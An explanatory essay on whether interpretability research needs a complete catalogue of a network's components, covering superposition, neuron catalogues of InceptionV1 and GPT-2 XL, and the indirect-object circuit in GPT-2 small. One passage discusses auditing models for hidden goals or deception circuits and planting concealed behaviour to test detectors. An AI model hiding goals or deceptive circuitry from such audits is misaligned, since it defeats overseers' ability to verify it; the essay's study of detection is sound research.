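# Does Interpretability Research Need a Map of a Network's Components First?

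## What mapping a network means, and what it would be needed for

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internals. Developers write a neural network's training procedure, and the network learns its behaviour from examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, notes that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. It defines understanding as knowing enough about those mechanisms to predict what the network will do, or to achieve something practical with it, such as controlling it more precisely.

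Interpretability researchers disagree about the order of work. The map-first view holds that they should begin with a systematic catalogue of a network's parts and what each part does, then use it to explain particular behaviours. The task-first view holds that they can begin with a behaviour, a concept or a practical problem and examine only the relevant internals. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind has adopted a pragmatic, task-first programme. It judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. The researcher Leo Gao instead argues for working towards full understanding.

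The answer determines where a good deal of scarce effort goes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that building a certain kind of catalogue for a language model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the most capable models are far larger. They worry that using so many resources could delay safeguards that need fewer. But if some safety questions do need a map, no number of quick studies will answer them, and years spent on those studies may not bring the map much closer.

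### What researchers have from the start

The language models behind today's AI assistants are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, so the list for "she" can pick up information from a name earlier in the sentence. Each layer also contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is made up of neurons and works on each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, applies a simple function to it (in the original transformer, one that turns negative values into zero) and contributes the result to the MLP's output.

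Each layer adds its results to the list it received. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h for the list that enters a layer:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the end, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a particular input.

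Anyone who has the model can inspect all of this. Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", points out in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that neuroscientists can record only some neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, while researchers studying an artificial network can record all of them for as many inputs as they like. These researchers also have every connection and its weight from the start. Neuroscientists are still working towards a full wiring diagram of the brain, and Olah notes that even this would not give them the strength of each connection.

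So researchers lack a description of what the parts do. A map is a systematic list of a network's components that describes each one's function and is not made to explain one particular behaviour. A component is any part into which researchers divide a network for study. They have not settled which parts to use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists individual neurons, features, circuits and the joint activity of populations of units as rival answers, and according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

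### Why a list of neurons is not enough

The obvious map would be a list of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the convenient case, an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. A feature here is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network represents.

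Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads have the same problem. Whole layers are too coarse to help.

The leading explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions in its activations. A direction is just a fixed pattern across the numbers, and a feature is present to the extent that the activations contain its pattern. A small case shows how this can work at all. Take two neurons, so that any activation is a point on a plane, and three features to store: "the text is French", "the text is computer code" and "the text is a recipe". Two of them could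 have a neuron each, but the third would have nowhere to go. So place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

- French: (1, 0)
- code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- recipe: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read off how much French there is, multiply the activations by the French direction entry by entry and add up. Because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, this reading picks up minus 0.5 of each of the other features:

reading of French = French − 0.5 × code − 0.5 × recipe

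| What the input contains | French reading | Code reading | Recipe reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| French only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French and code | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present alone, a function that turns negative numbers into zero removes the interference. When two are present, the same function leaves the right two, but at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the information is lost. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If the three features occur independently, two or more coincide in about 0.03% of inputs when each is present 1% of the time, and in half of inputs when each is present half the time.

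Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature. The first gives 1 for French and −0.5 for code or recipes. The second gives 0 for French and responds to code and recipes with opposite signs. Even a careful catalogue of the two neurons would not be a list of the three features.

A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, and the interference between any two can be much smaller than 0.5. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks and found that the networks stored more extra features as the features became sparser. The directions settled into regular shapes, including pentagons and tetrahedrons. Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work by Lecomte and others in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to give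 each feature its own. It is also uncertain whether all features are single directions. There is good evidence that some are, but there are counterexamples for others.

### The tools

A few methods recur in almost every study. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples to detect one chosen concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that needs no labels. It learns a large list of features, called a feature dictionary, and learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few entries from that list. The part of the activations it fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change what the model does.

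Other methods test causes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to see what changes. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the two prompts are "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying a component's activations from the Italian run into the French one pushes the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries the difference between the runs. The test cannot detect what the two runs share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

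A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Its faithfulness is how well it reproduces what the full network does.

### Two workflows

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of working with these tools. In what they call reverse engineering, researchers divide the network into parts, describe what each part does and then test the descriptions. If a description fails, they change either the description or the division. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept the network might use or a role its parts might play, and then look for the parts that represent that concept or play that role.

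The argument for reverse engineering is that networks often do not work the way people would guess. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding them. Someone probing such a model for fins and scales would have no reason to probe for fingers. A probe finds only concepts that someone has already thought of and labelled. It can also detect a concept in activations that the network never uses to produce its output.

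Reverse engineering also has a weakness, in the description step. A common method is to collect the inputs that activate a component most strongly and look for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues cite research in which this method produced plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. In another study, on the language model BERT, people gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. A catalogue built this way can be long and detailed and still contain many wrong entries.

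These workflows do not exactly match the map-first and task-first approaches. The usual search for a circuit mixes the two. Researchers pick a task, take ready-made parts such as attention heads, use patching to find the ones that affect the task, and describe only those. They have to divide the network into parts, but without explaining what the remaining heads are for. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a different distinction, between top-down methods, which start from hypotheses about the algorithm a model might be running, and bottom-up methods, which start from data. A project is map-first, in the sense used here, if it tries to describe the parts in general before anyone has a particular behaviour to explain.

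### Three claims about what must come first

"Mapping must come first" can express at least three different claims, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave the others untouched.

The **necessity claim** is that no explanation of a behaviour is possible without a map. A single explanation made without a map would refute it, if that explanation correctly predicted what happens on new inputs and under untried ablations or patches. The claim would gain support if task-first explanations repeatedly failed for lack of a map, for instance because a head that nobody had examined took over when the known ones were switched off. Even without such evidence, the claim looks too strong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that studying behaviour can itself guide the search for mechanisms, by revealing new things to explain and listing the aspects of them that need explaining.

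The answer depends heavily on what counts as an explanation, though. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a strict standard, advocated by some researchers, that requires an explanation to give the complete causal path from input to output. The well-known account of induction heads fails this standard. Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by looking for an earlier "A" and attending to what followed it. The account leaves out how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting another one. The field has not widely adopted the strict standard. If it did, explaining one behaviour would start to resemble mapping a large part of the network. The claim that a map is necessary would then be nearly true by definition, but it would give researchers little guidance on how to organise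 their work.

The weaker **efficiency claim**, probably closer to what most map-builders have in mind, is that work goes faster or gets further with a map. Only comparisons can settle this. Ideally, several teams would work on the same problem in the same model, some with a catalogue and some without, and the comparison would include simple alternatives such as a probe or just asking the model. The claim would be supported if the teams with the catalogue found things the others missed, or found them sooner, and weakened if the simple methods did as well. Sharkey and colleagues complain that fair comparisons of this kind, on realistic tasks not chosen to favor the method, are uncommon.

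It is also hard to decide how much of the effort of building a catalogue to count towards a single experiment. A catalogue takes a lot of work to build, but a good one could serve many later projects, so counting all of that work towards one experiment would overstate the effort it required. Ignoring the work would bias comparisons with experiments that don't use a catalogue.

The **absence claim** is that only a complete map can show that something is not in a network, such as a hidden goal or a capacity for deception. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "enumerative safety" for assurance that depends on examining all of a model's components. Behavioural tests can reveal that a capability is present, but a model that passes them might still behave differently on an untested input. Examining only part of the model's internals can also miss something. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that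 examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, when the circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state their coverage, and write that they found nothing "within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores" (those that a measure of influence ranks highest) instead of claiming that nothing exists.

One can hold this claim and reject the other two. Barez and colleagues themselves suggest pragmatic work for teams that want immediate safety interventions, and pursuing complete understanding for teams that want to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour in the long term.

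Evidence on the absence claim is harder to get, because nobody knows what an ordinary model does not contain. Researchers can get around this by planting something in a model and asking others, who do not know what it is, to find it. If partial methods miss the planted thing and a catalogue reveals it, that supports the claim. If partial methods reliably find it, and also find nothing in models where nobody planted anything, their error rate is known. That would not prove absence, but it might be enough for many decisions, and it would weaken the case for requiring a full map.

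A complete map also has to be possible. It would need to include every component that matters and describe each one correctly, since a feature with a harmless-looking label can still contribute to deceptive behaviour. If every catalogue turns out to leave part of the network that no one can describe, the absence claim could be true without giving anyone a reason to map first, because the map it requires would never be completed.

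## Cataloguing neurons in an image model and in GPT-2 XL

Chris Olah's team at OpenAI was the first to attempt a sizeable map, and it chose InceptionV1. This model sorts photographs into categories and won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet competition. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to inspect one by one. By 2020 the team had spent thousands of hours studying them.

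In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) explicitly put the map first, giving two steps for reverse engineering a network: correctly understand all the neurons, then understand the weights that connect them. The neurons come first because a weight's meaning depends on what they respond to. A weight of 0.3 means nothing by itself, but if it connects a neuron that responds to wheels to one that responds to cars, it means that wheels count as evidence for a car. The first layer is an exception because its weights connect to the colours of pixels, which we already understand.

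### Sorting 1,056 neurons into families

The catalogue grew out of Olah's project of thinking at least briefly about every neuron. He and his colleagues grouped the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families and published the result. Members of a family respond to variants of the same thing, such as one shape in a dozen orientations.

| Layer | Some of the families |
|---|---|
| 1 | edges (in the form of Gabor filters), contrasts between colours |
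| 2 | edges regardless of their exact position |
| 3 | lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 4 | curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| 5 | boundaries of objects, spirals, parting fur, very small heads |

The team suspected that some of the families were real divisions in the network, but saw many others as just convenient groupings. It studied many neurons for only a few minutes, though some got an entire article. It found no simple description for a fair number of neurons in the fifth layer.

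To describe a neuron, the researchers combined several kinds of evidence. In feature visualisation, a program adjusts an image step by step until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. Dataset examples are photographs that make it fire. *Feature Visualization*, an earlier article on the first method, notes that dataset examples can cover the whole range from weak to strong firing, while optimisation generally yields one extreme. But photographs can be misleading. Olah describes a neuron that fires for photographs of dogs' heads, which might be responding to the snout or to a kind of fur that only heads have. The optimised image contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as a head, so "dog head" is the better label. The team also looked at a neuron's strongest weights from the previous layer and to the next one, to see how the network builds it and what it feeds into.

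This was slow, but it caught things that a quicker, automatic method had missed. That method, which matches neurons to labelled concepts, had paired one neuron with cats, but on inspection the neuron seemed to respond to whiskers pointing left. Olah counted about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons as understood "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers.

### The argument of "Zoom In"

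In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) based their case for this research on three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in the activations. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously. The third, which they call universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. They labelled all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

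The third claim matters most for how much work mapping takes. If it holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features once and reuse it on every new model. If it fails, each model needs its own catalogue, which is no longer useful once the model falls out of use. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for the claim, having found curve detectors and a few other simple families in four different image networks. They wrote that its failure would not be fatal to the study of circuits, but that researchers would then have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope these stopped changing every year.

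The essay also proposed a standard of proof for interpretability, which had no agreed way to judge its results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies, both of which measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues suggested studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims that an experiment could refute. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They acknowledged that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about what the model does, but hoped that with enough effort researchers could break the broad statements down into narrow ones.

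Some of what the researchers found would have been hard to find any other way. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. Nobody had predicted these neurons, though they make sense in hindsight, because a sharp object in front of a blurred background produces this pattern at its edge. Few people would think to probe for it, as with the fisherman's fingers, and that is a real point in favour of cataloguing.

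### Reading the curve detectors and rebuilding them

The best-studied entry in the catalogue is a family of ten neurons in the fifth layer, each of which responds to curves in a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, first checked that the label was right. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had fired for them. Strong firing reliably meant a curve in the right orientation. Weak firing was a less reliable sign and far more common. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and visualisations of what had excited the neuron showed such curves in many of the patches. The researchers also tested drawings of curves with controlled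 orientation and curvature, which drove some activations to 24 standard deviations above average. They found that the neurons are fragile, since tiny changes to a drawing could change the response dramatically.

The next step was to explain how the network computes this, and here the catalogue did some work. Curve detectors in the fifth layer get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the fourth, through a 5 × 5 grid of weights that covers neighbouring positions in the image. Here is a simplified grid with invented numbers, for two neurons that both prefer an arch:

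```
-0.2  -0.2   1.0  -0.2  -0.2
-0.2   1.0  -0.2   1.0  -0.2
 1.0  -0.2  -0.2  -0.2   1.0
-0.2  -0.2  -0.2  -0.2  -0.2
-0.2  -0.2  -0.2  -0.2  -0.2
```

If the earlier detector fires with strength 1 at the five positions along the arch, the total is 5. If it fires at five positions straight across the third row, the total is 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4. The later neuron therefore responds when small pieces of curve line up into a larger one. Olah and colleagues found this pattern in the real weights, with strong positive values along the curve and small negative values or zeros around it. The weights from earlier detectors of the opposite curve were negative along its length, so a U shape suppresses a neuron that responds to an arch. Someone who doesn't know what the fourth-layer neurons respond to couldn't interpret these weights.

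*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports a network that the researchers built by hand to test their account of the trained neurons, since it is easy to read a story into a grid of numbers. Olah describes a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers without copying the trained weights. It followed the team's account, in which edges combine into lines, lines into early curves, and early curves into full ones. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the real ones did, across a range of sizes and orientations, but they lacked the originals' tolerance for different colours and textures. The reconstruction had around 50,000 weights, but these are easier to understand than their number suggests, because neurons in the same family are nearly rotated copies of each other and explaining one explains most of the others.

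The team ran a different kind of test deeper in the network, where separate neurons respond to left-facing and right-facing animal heads. When they removed the detector for right-facing heads, the network misclassified animals facing right.

This is the clearest example from the period of a catalogue leading to an explanation. It meets the standard set in "Zoom In", since the hand-built network could easily have failed to respond to curves. It also supports the efficiency claim, because the labels for lines and early curves made the later weights readable. The labels had other uses too. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reports that a 2021 study by Voss and others found that all 30 curve-related features in one part of the fifth layer were in just one of its four branches.

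It is unclear how far the result generalises. The team chose curves partly because they are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the input. They expected the work to take a week and it took months, though they say they understood the basics at first glance. They explained one part of the network, and nobody used the curve circuit to explain why InceptionV1 labels a particular photograph a fireboat.

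### Neurons that respond to cats and cars

Deeper in the network, Olah and colleagues ran into polysemantic neurons, including one that fires for cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The optimised images for this neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle property in common. Knowing what the neuron responded to didn't help the researchers much, because a positive weight from it to a neuron in the next layer could be due to either the cats or the cars.

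Another case is a bigger problem for a complete catalogue. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which Olah and colleagues called superposition. A catalogue that labelled each of those neurons "dog" would be roughly right about every one of them but would leave out the car. In his slides, Olah asks whether some features are never found because they are always small parts of many neurons. This matters for the absence claim because even a finished list of neurons, with a sensible label for each, could not show that something is missing from the network.

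### GPT-4 labels every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Large language models have too many neurons for people to inspect by hand. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 text model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 MLP neurons, about thirty times as many as InceptionV1, and it was small by the standards of 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to inspect the neurons instead.

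First, GPT-4 receives the 20 text excerpts, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most, together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Then GPT-4 sees only the explanation and some other text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation and 0 means that they are useless. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes the explanation "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

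Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a stricter score that Bills and colleagues devised. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model runs, and measures how much the model's output changes:

score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

An explanation scores 1 if the substitution changes nothing and 0 if it does no better than substituting a constant. This score fits the purpose of a map better than the correlation does, because it tests whether the explanation captures what the rest of the network receives from the neuron. But it took a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

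OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. It reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply as the model under study got larger. Human explanations scored higher than GPT-4's.

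Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the accuracy of 300 of the best labels, drawn from the roughly 1,700 with a score of 0.8 or more. They put words that fit each label into new sentences, and the neuron fired in 64% of cases. They also collected text that made the neuron fire, and the label covered only half of it. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday. Among these 300, labels with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

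Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring used ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random, so it would expose the mistake only if at least one of the random five contained "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

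Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the labelled neurons affect the model's behaviour. If a set of neurons carries the year, patching them from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They also tested unit conversion, number comparison, verb tenses and capital cities. On most of the tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept worked far better, but it took hundreds of neurons, and they found no task on which a single neuron was enough.

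This is close to the worst outcome for a catalogue, because someone who used it to decide which neurons to edit would have done about as well by guessing.

### Too early, or the wrong parts

On one reading, the map was premature because the tools for describing neurons were too weak, and better tools would give a better map. OpenAI's results offer some support for this. Scores improved when the explaining model was larger, and again when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its explanation. Transluce, an interpretability organisation, later fine-tuned both the explaining model and the predicting model, generated several candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the best. The price also fell. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with one open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

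The GPT-2 XL catalogue also came too early because Bills and colleagues' labels covered only what excites each neuron. Olah's team had described how the network builds its neurons and what they feed into as well. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or add one to a count of sentences, and its label would be the same in both cases. Labels of this kind don't get anyone to the second step of Olah's plan, however accurate they are.

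The other reading is that neurons were the wrong parts to catalogue. An experiment by Bills and colleagues gives some support to this reading. They searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could explain well, repeatedly adjusting a direction to raise its score and then writing a new explanation. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the search optimised the score used to measure them. The directions that are easiest to explain also may not be the ones the model uses. Still, the results show that layer 10 contains patterns GPT-4 can describe much better than it can describe single neurons.

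*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) had already mapped InceptionV1 without dividing it into neurons. The researchers ran a million images through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They laid these out on a plane with similar ones close together, divided the plane into a grid, and produced an image for the average activation in each cell. They compared neurons to letters, and argued that people learn more about English by looking at words. The atlas also exposed a weakness that let them change the classifier's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark" by adding a picture of a baseball. But an atlas covers only the kinds of activation that its images produce, and its averages are hard to use as components. It gives an overview of what a layer represents, but not the list of connected components that Olah's second step needs.

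The second reading explains more. Better tools might have corrected the wrong labels on neurons in GPT-2 XL, but they would not have helped with the neuron for cats and cars, whose description was already right. This reading is not an argument against mapping in general, since "Zoom In" had defined features as directions from the start and treated neurons as a convenient special case. Researchers who still wanted a catalogue mostly switched to cataloguing the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Neuronpedia, a public website, now lets users search 50 million such features and other vectors.

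Replacing neurons with directions does not make the labels true, though. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the words "related to", and Huang and colleagues' complaint about this vagueness (does "pizza and related food items" include all Italian food?) applies equally to a label for a direction. The change also gave up one advantage of neurons, which is that a network has a known number of them, so researchers can tell when their list is complete. Researchers have to discover directions, and they can't tell from the network when they have found them all.

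## Explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 small without a catalogue

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues, mostly at Redwood Research, started with one behaviour of GPT-2 small and looked only for the parts that produce it. The paper came out between the catalogues of InceptionV1 and GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and the group had no catalogue of these heads.

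The behaviour is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, drop the one that appears twice and output the other. They generated their sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

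The model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. The researchers measured the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. Each point multiplies the odds by e (about 2.72), so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". However, the measure ignores all other words, and the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses its own prompts and counts right and wrong answers, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model.

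### From the answer back to the names

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a form of activation patching they call path patching. Each test needs a second sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". They run the model on the original sentence but replace one head's output with its output on the second sentence. They hold all the other heads at their original values, so the change cannot reach the output through another head. If the difference between the model's scores for the two original names falls, the head contributes directly to the answer.

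Three heads in the later layers stood out. They attended strongly to "Mary", and the researchers suspected that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. To find out why these "name movers" attend to Mary and not to John, the researchers repeated the patching with the name movers as the target instead of the output. Two further rounds led back to the heads that detect the repeated name and the heads that provide their input.

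| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | store, at the word "went", that "John" came just before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | send the same signal by attending from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
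| Name movers | 3 | attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | take over if someone ablates the name movers |

The group did have one piece of a map, because earlier work had described induction heads. These heads continue a repeated pattern, finding the right place with the help of previous-token heads, which store at each position the token that came just before it. Wang and colleagues confirmed that two of their heads do this on repeated sequences of random tokens. But a head that only did this would predict "went" after the second "John". In this circuit, the output of the induction heads points to where "John" first appeared. A catalogue entry for these heads would have been correct but would not have explained their role here.

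The researchers also tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. They patched in those heads' output from a sentence with the first two names swapped, so "John" was still the repeated name but the position information now pointed to "Mary". The difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". When they kept the correct position but replaced the name with a random one, the difference was still 2.45. The heads therefore transmit both the name and its position, and the position matters more.

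To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, replacing its output with an average over sentences with three unrelated names. The difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of it. They also used their account to design sentences that should cause errors, reasoning that if GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should interfere. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John did not increase errors (0.4%). The researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit, but their account did predict the model's behaviour on inputs that were not used to develop it.

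### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit explains less of the behaviour than the figure of 87% suggests. Averaging removes whatever varies between the sentences and keeps what they have in common, including the fact that a name comes next. So the circuit explains which name the model picks, but not why it picks a name at all. Wang and colleagues also left all the MLPs running. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the difference fell to −1.1, although ablating any one of them had little effect. The MLPs do something essential to the task, but Wang and colleagues did not work out what it is.

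When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the model should have failed by their account, but the difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over, an effect researchers now call self-repair. Using path patching on the ablated model, they found eight backup name movers. Four of these also behave much like name movers in the intact model. The other four differ, including two that copy both names equally. One of the negative heads also began to raise the right name's score after the ablation. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

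Self-repair complicates any method that judges a part by removing it, because a head that is important in the intact model can appear dispensable when ablated. It is also the kind of failure that would support the necessity claim, because heads that nobody had examined took over from the known ones. But the researchers found the backups without a catalogue, by repeating their own test. A catalogue might have helped them spot the four that resemble name movers. It probably wouldn't have listed those heads as backups, because they act as backups only after an ablation, and people make catalogues from ordinary runs.

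The two negative name movers are still puzzling. Removing both from the circuit raised the difference from 3.10 to 4.07, above the full model's. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident in its predictions, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The circuit failed the researchers' hardest test. They call a circuit complete if removing any set of its heads has about the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. Theirs passed for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they used a search procedure to find the worst sets, the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, nearly as large as the difference they were trying to explain. These sets mixed heads from several classes in no recognisable pattern, so they gave little indication of what the circuit was missing.

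"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. Judged only on faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit matches the full model's score, the smaller circuit would have looked better even though it leaves out more of what the model does.

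### Larger models and automatic search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that such studies share. Researchers choose a behaviour, some prompts and a measure, decide which parts to divide the network into, and then patch repeatedly until they have removed as much as they can. Conmy and colleagues automated the last step. Their program starts at the output and works backwards through the connections, replacing what each one carries with its value on a sentence without the behaviour. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, the program deletes the connection for good.

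Conmy and colleagues tested their program on a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, for prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next number should be above 17. The program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which were in the circuit found by hand, and it found all five types of component. It was less reliable elsewhere. On the indirect-object task, it missed the negative heads unless the threshold was very small. On two tiny networks that run a known algorithm, it did poorly with one kind of replacement activation but recovered the circuit perfectly with another. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the circuits they checked the program against probably contain mistakes. The program only finds the parts of a circuit, so people still have to work out what they do.

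That second job turned out to be the harder one in a large model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. It examined only how the model, once it knows the right answer to a multiple-choice question, produces that answer's letter. A 7-billion-parameter version can't do this. It chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, compared with 68% for the large model.

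The existing tools worked on Chinchilla with little change. A set of 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the correct letter, and patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen questions. One group of heads attends to the correct letter and copies it. Lieberum and colleagues then studied how these heads select that letter. Their best guess was that the heads use something like "the nth item in a list". If so, the account should still hold when random letters replace the labels A to D, but it held only partly, recovering between a third and a half of the effect. They also found some of their patching results confusing and suspected self-repair.

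Chinchilla is an old model now, but later work has mostly improved the search for parts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark with four tasks, including indirect objects and school science questions, and models of up to 8 billion parameters. It measures faithfulness as

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

where each term is a difference in score like the one Wang and colleagues used, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. The benchmark computes this for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It then reports two results, because researchers had been using the word for two things. One result rewards circuits that do the task well. The other rewards circuits that match the model, flaws included. The negative name movers show why this matters, since leaving them out improves a circuit's performance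 and makes it a worse description of GPT-2 small.

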